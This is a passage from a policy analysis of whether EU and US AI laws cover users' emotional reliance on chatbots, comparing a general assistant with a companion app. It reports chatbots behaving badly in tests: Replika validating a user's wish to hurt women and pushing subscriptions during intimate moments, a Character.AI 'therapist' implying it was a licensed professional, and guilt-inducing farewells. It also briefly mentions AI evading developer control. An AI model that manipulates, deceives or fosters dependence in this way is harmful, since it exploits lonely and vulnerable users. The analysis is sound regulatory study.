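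The gap comes partly from Annex III's list of uses and partly from the method of sorting systems by intended purpose. If the list named emotional support, System B, the companion app, would be high-risk. System A, the general assistant, would be too if the draft's approach survived, unless its provider consistently excluded emotional support. The Commission would not accept a disclaimer that the marketing contradicts, but a provider could write "not for emotional support" into every document, promote nothing of the kind, and still have the same people using its product for emotional support. A longer list would not solve that problem, because it comes from the method.

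The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the disclosure duty adds

Article 50(1) has applied to both kinds of chatbot since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well-informed and observant. If the system is also meant for groups who are vulnerable because of age or disability, the provider must take their characteristics into account.

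Under the Commission's guidelines on this article, according to the Future of Life Institute, a statement at the start of each conversation can be enough, but users who are in distress or at risk of becoming attached may need repeated reminders in continued interactions. This is a small interaction-based element in a tier that otherwise takes no account of how a relationship develops. Because it appears in guidance, a provider can dispute it more easily than if it were in the Act itself.

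Reminders that a chatbot is software may not do much to reduce reliance. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the harm can occur even when users know they are talking to software, and cites evidence that labels may deepen their trust. Krook also recalls ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. The adult who talks to System A for three hours a night has probably never mistaken it for a person. Saar is a little more hopeful and thinks disclosure can reduce confusion at the start, but agrees that it can't address effects that accumulate over months.

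### How far the bans reach

Article 5 is the best evidence that the AI Act does not regulate by purpose alone. Two of its bans could apply to a chatbot that people rely on emotionally, and both cover practices that have a certain effect as well as those intended to have it.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
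| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting behaviour |
| Decision | One that the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate condition |
| Harm | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely | Significant, and either caused or reasonably likely |

The Future of Life Institute emphasises that Article 5(1)(b) doesn't mention intended purpose. A provider can therefore break it unintentionally, even with a general assistant that nobody markets for emotional support. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission also expects providers not to release systems, including general-purpose ones, that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited manner. One of its examples is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities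 to sell them expensive medical products.

But these conditions exclude most of what the previous section described. The assistant that answers a divorced woman's midnight message with "I'm here whenever you want to talk" deceives nobody. Its warmth may come from training that rewards pleasing answers, but that is hard to call a purposefully manipulative technique. It is also hard to identify a decision she would not otherwise have taken, because she drifted into a habit over ninety nights without ever deciding to stop ringing her friends. The guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps fit the wording much better, because the app applies a recognisable technique just when someone has decided to leave. A regulator would still have to connect the extra minutes the user stays with significant harm.

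In a 2026 report on companion chatbots, DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at SciencesPo in Paris, and BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, argue that companion apps violate Article 5(1)(a) and describe the obstacles to proving it. They read "purposefully" as referring to the product's intended use, not to what its developer personally wanted. If they are right, the one ban that covers everyone regardless of age or circumstances also depends on intended purpose.

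Article 5(1)(b) does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, but it protects fewer people. It covers a 15-year-old because of age but not an adult who is lonely or grieving, since the Commission's guidelines require membership of one of the listed groups and exclude temporary states of mind. The report notes that these adults may be the people companion apps attract most.

Both bans also require significant harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal specified physical or psychological harm, but the adopted text omits both adjectives. The clinic and BEUC complain in their summary that the requirement often excludes psychological harm. In their more careful legal analysis, they acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines include such harm and identify the obstacle as how severe it must be. From the Commission's examples, they infer that a chatbot meets the severity threshold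 when it creates dependency that can lead to self-harm or harm to others. They object that this allows manipulation that falls short of the threshold.

Harm that builds up slowly is harder still. Krook accepts that the Act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent much of that harm, because each conversation may look insignificant. The trials in the previous section mostly found small average effects or none, so an authority could hardly use them to argue that a general assistant is reasonably likely to cause an ordinary adult significant harm. It would have a better case about a particular design feature and a particular group, such as teenagers.

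Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that by early 2026, a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, and that enforcement powers are split among many national bodies. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case needs its own assessment under Article 5, which contains the bans. There has been more enforcement under data protection law. In May 2025, the Italian authority fined Replika's developer €5 million over its handling of personal data, partly because it checked users' ages poorly. The fine was not based on emotional dependence.

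The Omnibus added a ban to Article 5 that does not depend only on a system's intended use. Since 2 December 2026, the Article has also prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also systems whose design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has adequate safeguards. A general-purpose image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its terms of use forbid such images. The European Parliament and Council list safeguards that include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

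The AI Act now has a provision that makes a product unlawful because of a foreseeable outcome, even when that outcome is not the product's purpose. A similar rule for emotional reliance would be difficult to write. An inspector can check for a forbidden image by entering a prompt, and can repeat the test the next day, but nobody can reproduce on demand what ninety nights of conversation do to one person. A comforting answer is also usually harmless, unlike the image.

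### What BEUC's testers found

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also tested three chatbots for six weeks between December 2025 and January 2026, with an invented user for each. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and talked to Replika. "Maya" asked a "therapist" on Character.AI about her mental health and a violent relationship. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. The conversations were unscripted and lasted about half an hour each.

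Replika began to flirt with Mark although he had left it in "friend" mode, and it proposed dates and hotel stays unprompted. It offered a paid subscription more often when the conversation was emotionally or sexually intense. When Mark said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, the app validated his feelings. It responded far better to suicidal thoughts, providing helplines.

The therapist on Character.AI was inconsistent about whether it was a real professional. It promised Maya confidentiality despite signs of serious danger, and it did not respond more urgently when she mentioned a child in the violent household. My AI behaved best. It refused romance with Anna and kept referring her to trusted adults and support services, though it sometimes ended the conversation abruptly when she was distressed.

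Age checks were weak. Character.AI and My AI rejected a user who entered too low an age, but then let the user register with the same email address and a higher age. Only Replika blocked the email address from being used again.

These observations are useful for showing what the products can do, but not for comparing them. Each chatbot was tested with only one invented user, so Replika may have behaved romantically partly because its user, Mark, was looking for romance. The testers mostly used free versions, and the models have probably changed since. The tests also couldn't show actual harm because the users were invented, but Article 5 requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely.

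The therapist chatbot comes closest to meeting the conditions of Article 5(1)(a). A chatbot that lets a user believe it is a qualified professional deceives her, and she may therefore decide not to seek help elsewhere. If she lives in a violent home, the harm could be grave. Character.AI would point to its notices that the character is neither a real person nor a licensed professional. Replika's subscription offers are also aimed at a specific decision, whether to subscribe, but the price is seldom a significant harm. None of this depends on how attached the user is, which suggests that Article 5 is better suited to specific deceptions than to reliance itself.

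The tests also show that a declared purpose can be unstable. Character.AI used to advertise "AI that feels alive" and now emphasises creativity and play. Slogans are evidence of purpose under Article 3(12), so a company can change that evidence by rewriting its homepage, even if the conversations stay the same. The testers treat Snapchat's My AI as a companion, but Snapchat's support page describes it much like a general assistant, offering trivia, gift ideas and dinner suggestions. Neither discrepancy affected the risk tier, because the high-risk list doesn't include companionship or everyday suggestions of this kind.

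### Classifying Systems A and B

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules but left the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) unchanged. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonised standard for the high-risk rules appeared only in October 2026. The table applies the resulting dates to the two invented products.

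| Rule | Applies from | System A, the general assistant | System B, the companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | 2 February 2025 | Only if its conduct meets every condition | Only if its conduct meets every condition |
| Disclosure, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk uses, Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Not for emotional support; possibly for other uses, if the draft guidelines stand | No, unless it is meant to read emotions from biometric data such as voice |
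| Regulated products, Article 6(1) and Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Only with a medical purpose | Only with a medical purpose |

Both systems therefore belong to the transparency tier today. It makes no difference that System B's provider did not train the underlying model.

The two products could fall into different risk tiers in December 2027. The general assistant, System A, is more likely than the companion app, System B, to become high-risk, for reasons unrelated to users' loneliness. System B has one purpose, which its provider describes consistently and Annex III doesn't list, so the draft guidelines wouldn't class it as high-risk. System A's provider offers it for everything, and would have to exclude recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all its materials to be sure of avoiding that classification.

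Article 5 protects the 15-year-old better than the adult on either system, because age is one of the vulnerabilities it lists. Three hours of use a night would not be enough to prove a violation, however. An authority would have to show that the system exploits the teenager's age, materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That case would be worth bringing if System B answered each goodnight with a plea to stay. For the adult who finds System A kind and keeps returning, the Act currently requires only a notice that the system is software, and perhaps a reminder.

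## Do thresholds of computing power, capability or user numbers catch emotional reliance?

A threshold based on size applies to a general-purpose chatbot whatever its provider says the product is for. System A's provider can't avoid such a threshold by rewriting its terms of use, as it might avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules. But the adult who talks to System A every night benefits only if the duties triggered by the threshold address her situation, and legislators wrote most of these duties with weapons and cyberattacks in mind.

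### The EU's threshold for models

The AI Act regulates a general-purpose model separately from any chatbot that runs on it. As a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission asks whether training it took at least 10^23 operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025) and whether it can generate language or certain kinds of images and video. Developers of such models must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, with exemptions for open-source releases, but neither the test nor these duties address how the models affect users.

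Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 operations. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. If that fails, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

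The Commission designates models using a list of criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The list starts with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation, and later includes the number of business customers and registered end users. In principle, the Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model because millions of people talk to it.

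The Act's definition of systemic risk makes it hard to treat emotional reliance as one. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Emotional attachment isn't specific to them, since people grew attached to ELIZA in the 1960s, and the developer of a small companion model would surely make that argument.

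### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. Three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or people who take high-stakes decisions.

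Part of this description fits emotional reliance. The Code highlights influence that works over many turns of conversation and that people can't reasonably detect, and a friendship with a chatbot develops over many turns. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" imply that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim. A regulator could point to a strategy if a developer had trained its model to maximise the time people spend with it. Warmth that merely emerged from training is as hard to fit under this description as under the Article 5 ban on purposefully manipulative techniques.

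A more promising provision of the Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and gives public mental health as one example to consider. Such a risk counts even if nobody intended it. OpenAI has published its own estimate of how many users show heightened attachment, so it could hardly call the subject too small to examine.

However, a duty to consider a risk is a weak one. The developer first judges whether the risk is systemic, and to argue that it is not, it could cite trials that found small average effects or none, or repeat the argument about ELIZA. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge that judgement, but it would need evidence of how a particular model affects its users, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

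### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on those that also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies means to check their claims.

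New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same computing threshold. It too reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The revenue test spares universities and start-ups, which might train a large model without having a compliance department. Illinois has a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

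California's definition of a catastrophe excludes emotional reliance almost completely. The statute's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides in different homes over a year, each would be a separate incident, and consoling people isn't on the list.

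Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, an event much closer to the law's subject than emotional reliance is. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These standards would also cover System B's provider, though the recommendations respond to escaped models and self-improving AI. The same announcement lists "children and companion chatbots" as a separate area of state law.

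California assigned emotional reliance to a different statute, so it would be unfair to call SB 53 a failure for missing it. But people who hear that a state regulates "the most powerful AI" may wrongly assume that the rules cover what the most popular assistants do to their users.

### Does computing power measure capability?

Training computation is becoming a worse stand-in for capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more out of each operation. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, Kaplan also expects that a developer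 could stay at the frontier without any training run going above 10^26 operations.

Under SB 53, one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the framework and reports required of it cover only its models above the threshold. A developer's best product could therefore be exempt from these duties while an older, less capable and more expensive one is subject to them.

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this could burden smaller developers and help richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that his objection relies on the claim that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure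 showed that this claim is wrong for most of Anthropic's recent models. The worry about costs is more reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would address much of it.

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 has held up better. It counts cumulative training computation, and Anthropic presumably wouldn't campaign for that figure if it expected its main models to fall below it. But 机器之心 reports that many of the 2026 models used far less than 10^26, so they may exceed the EU's threshold only narrowly. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Recital 111, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an initial one that capability benchmarks should supplement.

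Another early measurement has similar trouble. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. Kaplan's reply compares this loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 gives them, don't line up:

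| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The tuning that probably produces much of a chatbot's flattery and warmth also comes after pretraining, so the loss doesn't reflect it. Counting operations from the later stages as well doesn't solve this, because the count doesn't distinguish operations used to make a model charming from those used to make it good at chemistry.

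Counting computing power still has some use as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, because an official can check the total against the developer's bills without relying on anyone's description of the product.

### Does capability measure reliance?

Even a perfect measure of capability would be a poor guide to emotional reliance. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' attachment varied between versions of a single open model, all of which had the same amount of training computation. The adjustment that caused the difference needs almost no computing power compared with training.

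The 10^25 computing threshold probably covers the models behind most emotional conversations, though it wasn't designed to, because most British adults who seek comfort from AI use general-purpose products, and the popular ones generally run on large models. It misses companion apps that run on small models, which have fewer users, but those users came for a relationship. The threshold's coverage would be useful if the duties attached to it dealt with reliance, but at present they hardly do.

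Lawmakers could instead test for the capabilities that matter. Persuasion is the obvious candidate because the Code already covers it. A tester asks people for their opinion on a question, has them discuss it with the model, asks again, and compares the change with that of people who had no such conversation. A law could refer to the resulting score. But the score wouldn't predict that the woman who talks to System A about her divorce keeps coming back, because she may never change her mind about anything.

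A test of relationship simulation would be more relevant. Testers could run long, scripted conversations over several simulated weeks and score the replies on whether the model claims to have missed the user, presents itself as more understanding than her friends, or pleads when she says goodnight. They could also credit replies that encourage her to ring someone.

Such a test measures a tendency more than a capability. Almost any current chatbot can play a devoted friend on request, so testing for that ability would put them all in the same class. The test has to measure how a chatbot behaves when nobody has asked for devotion, and that depends partly on things the model's developer doesn't control. System B's provider, for example, adds a persona and its own instructions to a model that someone else trained. The same model might score well in a tax assistant and badly in System B, so the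 test would have to examine the finished product and be repeated after each significant change.

Scoring replies also doesn't measure their effect on people. That takes a trial like the British one, which is a lot to ask of a small company before every release. Simpler tests are easier to fit into a release schedule. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, so some form of testing is practical, at least for a company of that size.

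### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, is the EU's main law on online platforms and other intermediaries. Its strictest tier applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT in this tier as a "very large online search engine", the first AI chatbot to be placed there (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission based its decision on OpenAI's declared figure of about 159.1 million monthly users. China also uses user numbers as a trigger, with far lower thresholds.

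Designated services must assess and reduce their systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being among these risks. Article 34 of the DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, though for well-being the negative consequences must be serious. It applies regardless of what the provider intended, whether it used a manipulative technique, or whether the user belongs to a protected group. One of the law's recitals also mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. The DSA therefore fits unplanned reliance better than anything in the AI Act does.

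The DSA also gives outsiders some ways to check the provider's answers. The provider must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether the provider's countermeasures work. Other researchers can access only data that is public on the interface, which is of little use here because the conversations are private.

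Access for vetted researchers could matter a great deal, because the best figures on attachment to ChatGPT still come from OpenAI. An outside team could ask for anonymised statistics on how often the heaviest users return at night, or for the results of experiments in which OpenAI changed the model's tone. Researchers are unlikely to get a quick answer, because OpenAI may object on grounds of security or trade secrets, and data about intimate conversations needs strong safeguards.

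Weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the company must now include the advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a repository of the ads. Selling ads gives OpenAI a reason to keep people talking to ChatGPT, though that doesn't mean it will design ChatGPT to do so.

#### Why the search-engine label matters

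The DSA has no category for chatbots. Its strictest tier covers online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and search engines, and a private conversation with a chatbot is neither. The Commission applied that tier to ChatGPT by calling it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web", as reported in Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

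OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is the number of people who use ChatGPT's search function, as Search Engine Journal points out. A conversation about a user's divorce doesn't require a search, so OpenAI could argue that such conversations fall outside the designated service. It could cite Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for a designation of this kind three years earlier, see two replies. The decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. And Article 34 covers risks from a service's "related systems", which may include the chat function. Both arguments seem sound, particularly because the same model writes the search answers and the consoling ones. But they remain arguments until the Commission or a court adopts them, and the search-engine label may still steer attention towards familiar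 questions, such as which news sites ChatGPT cites before an election.

Some of the DSA's rules, including a ban on manipulative interface design and a duty to keep minors safe, apply only to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't bring it under them. If ChatGPT began making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, the Commission couldn't use that designation to apply the ban and would have to work through the slower risk assessment.

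#### When the first assessment is due

OpenAI doesn't yet have to submit a risk assessment. Stanciuc gives the compliance deadline as the end of November 2026, but the European Commission's notice allows four months and gives January 2027, as does Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI will then send its first assessment to the Commission.

The public will probably wait much longer. The DSA lets a company wait until three months after it receives its audit report to publish its assessment. The first large platforms came under these duties in August 2023, and their reports became public in November 2024. On the same timetable, the public would see ChatGPT's first assessment in about April 2028, and the published version may omit confidential details.

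#### A category for chatbots

The Commission must evaluate the DSA by November 2027, and one proposal is to use that review to add chatbots as a separate category. This would settle whether private conversations count. The user figure would include everyone who talks to the chatbot, whether or not they use web search, and legislators could decide which of the platform rules to extend to it. They would also need a definition that separates chatbots from the customer-service chat windows on millions of websites, although a threshold of 45 million users would exclude nearly all of those.

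The high threshold is also the proposal's main weakness in addressing emotional reliance. It makes sense for risks that grow with the number of users, such as election disinformation, but an app with few users can harm a lonely person as much as a popular one can. A new category with the old threshold would cover general assistants and leave out most companion apps.

### Systems A and B at each threshold

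System A's provider trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations and has 60 million monthly users in the EU. System B has 300,000 users and runs on an open-weight model trained with 10^24 operations.

| Threshold | System A, the general assistant | System B, the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model in the EU, about 10^23 operations | Above it; baseline duties | Above it, but the duties fall on the model's developer, with open-source exemptions |
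| Systemic risk in the EU, 10^25 operations | Five times the threshold; presumed to pose systemic risk | A tenth of the threshold; only if the Commission designates the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 10^26 operations | Half the threshold; not covered | A hundredth of the threshold; not covered |
| DSA, 45 million monthly EU users | Covered only if it counts as a search engine or platform with enough users | Not covered |

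The two American laws cover neither product, whatever the companies' revenue, because they apply only to companies that have trained a model above the computing threshold.

If the Commission followed the count that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, System A would reach the DSA's threshold of 45 million users only if at least three quarters of its 60 million users used its search function. If only half did, the assistant and its midnight conversations would stay out of the strictest tier, regardless of how many users turned to it for comfort. If System A did qualify, its provider would have to consider both the 15-year-old and the adult, since Article 34 names minors and also covers anyone's mental well-being. The AI Act's rules for systemic risk apply to System A's model in any case, but they leave its provider considerable freedom to conclude that neither person's situation amounts to a systemic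 risk.

No threshold creates a duty to look for signs of trouble in either person using System B. If the app grew a hundredfold, it would still have only 30 million users. Even with 60 million, it might not fit the DSA's categories, because its conversations are private and it doesn't search the web.

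## Which chatbots do US state companion laws cover?

Several US states regulate companion apps directly, so System B can't avoid their rules by staying small. It is less clear whether these laws also cover a general assistant such as System A, which people confide in even though it isn't sold for that purpose. That depends on how each state defines a chatbot, and often on the exemptions to that definition. Colorado is a useful first example because within about two years it passed one law that classifies AI by its role in important decisions and another that classifies it by whether it converses.

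### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, sorted systems much as the EU's high-risk list does. It covered AI used in important decisions about people's access to jobs, health care, education and housing, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations". It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, and it drew heavy industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It never took effect because Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, in May 2026.

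The replacement statute still concerns consequential decisions but drops the "high-risk" label. Its duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" such a decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Whether they apply therefore depends partly on what the tool did, which can be hard to establish. The state's draft rules of October 2026 would presume that a tool's output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is reasonable,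 though the draft lets companies rebut the presumption.

Neither version would have addressed emotional reliance, because when the woman in the earlier example tells System A about her divorce, nobody is deciding whether to hire her or lend her money.

Colorado dealt with chatbots in a separate law, House Bill 26-1263, known as the Chatbot Safety Act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets out how the laws fit together:

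| Law | Signed | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 | May 2024 | A high-risk AI system in a consequential decision | Replaced before it took effect |
| SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | An automated tool that materially influences a consequential decision | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| HB 26-1263 | 29 May 2026 | A public service that primarily simulates human conversation | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

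One product can come under both new laws. The first may apply when an employer uses System A to rank job applicants. The second can apply to the version the public uses, whether people ask it about tax or their marriages.

### Four kinds of definition

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sorts the state and federal legislative texts available in February 2026 into eleven groups. Five define chatbots in general, three define companion chatbots, and three concern mental health. The three companion definitions are based on what a chatbot can do, how it behaves, and what its maker intends.

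California's SB 243, adopted in 2025, is the model for definitions based on capability. According to Gluck and Fryc, it covers systems able to simulate social or relational interaction, regardless of how companies market them. Washington's 2026 law has similar wording, including the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Almost any current chatbot meets such a definition, so a law that uses one excludes very few chatbots unless it adds exemptions.

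New York's 2025 law defines companions by behaviour. A system qualifies only if it retains information from earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. This is narrower than California's test, since a chatbot may be capable of asking about someone's feelings without ever doing so unprompted.

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply its companion rules based on intent, covering systems designed or marketed to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. It would ban minors from using such systems and make adults verify their age. Other duties, such as disclosing that the system is not human, would apply to any system that meets the bill's wider definition of "chatbot". The bill had not passed when the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, reviewed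 it in August.

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act covers chatbots whether or not they form a relationship with the user. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) defines a chatbot as a system "accessible to the general public" that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. Legislators added the word "adaptive" after the bill was introduced, and it presumably excludes programs that only play back fixed answers. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) groups Colorado with Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska and calls their approach the broadest that states have adopted. It leaves Connecticut out of the group, though Connecticut has also passed a chatbot law.

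The chatbot proposals in Colorado, Idaho and Iowa borrow many of the duties in California's law, such as disclosure and a plan for users in crisis, but apply them to a wider class of products. The Joint Commission's description of the proposals as modelled on California's law can therefore be right without contradicting this grouping.

#### How many states have such laws

The number of states with chatbot laws depends on what one counts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five states that enacted them in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. In early 2026 the organisation was tracking 98 bills in 34 states. By June, Eichen and Leong counted eleven states with laws on consumer chatbots and expected Hawaii to follow within weeks. For the end of July, the Joint Commission reports 16 states in some places and 16 bills signed in 2026 in others.

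These figures aren't directly comparable. Eichen and Leong's list of eleven omits New Hampshire, Utah and Maine, so they evidently define a chatbot law more narrowly than the Future of Privacy Forum does. It is still safe to say that the number at least doubled within a year and that more than a dozen states now have some law of this type.

### Purpose returns through the exemptions

A definition that ignores purpose would cover many ordinary products, such as the chat window on an airline's website. Legislators usually exempt such products, and most of these exemptions depend on a product's purpose. California exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. New York exempts customer-service systems, efficiency and research tools, and systems that businesses use internally.

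The Joint Commission reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's SB 243 after industry representatives obtained changes that included the exemptions for smart speakers and video games. It also cites concerns that such a long list of exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbot providers from the law.

Colorado's list is longer still. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it in April, contains eleven exemptions. The Senate changed the bill again in committee and on the floor, so the wording of the signed act may differ in places, but the House text shows how legislators combined purpose with other tests.

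Some of the eleven exemptions depend only on the chatbot's purpose. A chatbot "primarily designed" for shopping or customer support is exempt, whatever else it can discuss. Suppose a lonely customer of an online pet shop talks to its support bot every evening about the dog that died. The bot remains exempt however personal the conversations become, unless they show that the shop designed it mainly for something else. A similar exemption covers tools designed and marketed to businesses for productivity, analysis or training.

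Other exemptions also depend on what the chatbot can do. A chatbot for a "narrow and discrete topic" is exempt only if it also cannot produce sexually explicit material or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. A recipe assistant built on a large language model would probably fail this condition unless its provider had blocked such conversations. Writing "for recipes only" in the terms of use would not be enough, since anyone can test the chatbot by sending it a message about suicide. This is a better design than an exemption based on purpose alone, though it doesn't settle how narrow a topic must be.

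Characters in video games and theme parks are exempt if they talk only about the game or the park. The exemption depends on what the chatbot actually discusses, which an inspector could check by raising other topics.

In May, a Senate committee broadened the exemptions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* removed the words "narrowly tailored" from the exemption for educational tools in schools. In the exemption for voice assistants, it changed the condition that the assistant cannot "maintain" dialogue about suicide to say "encourage" instead. It also added a twelfth exemption, for chat features inside other software that are not designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence.

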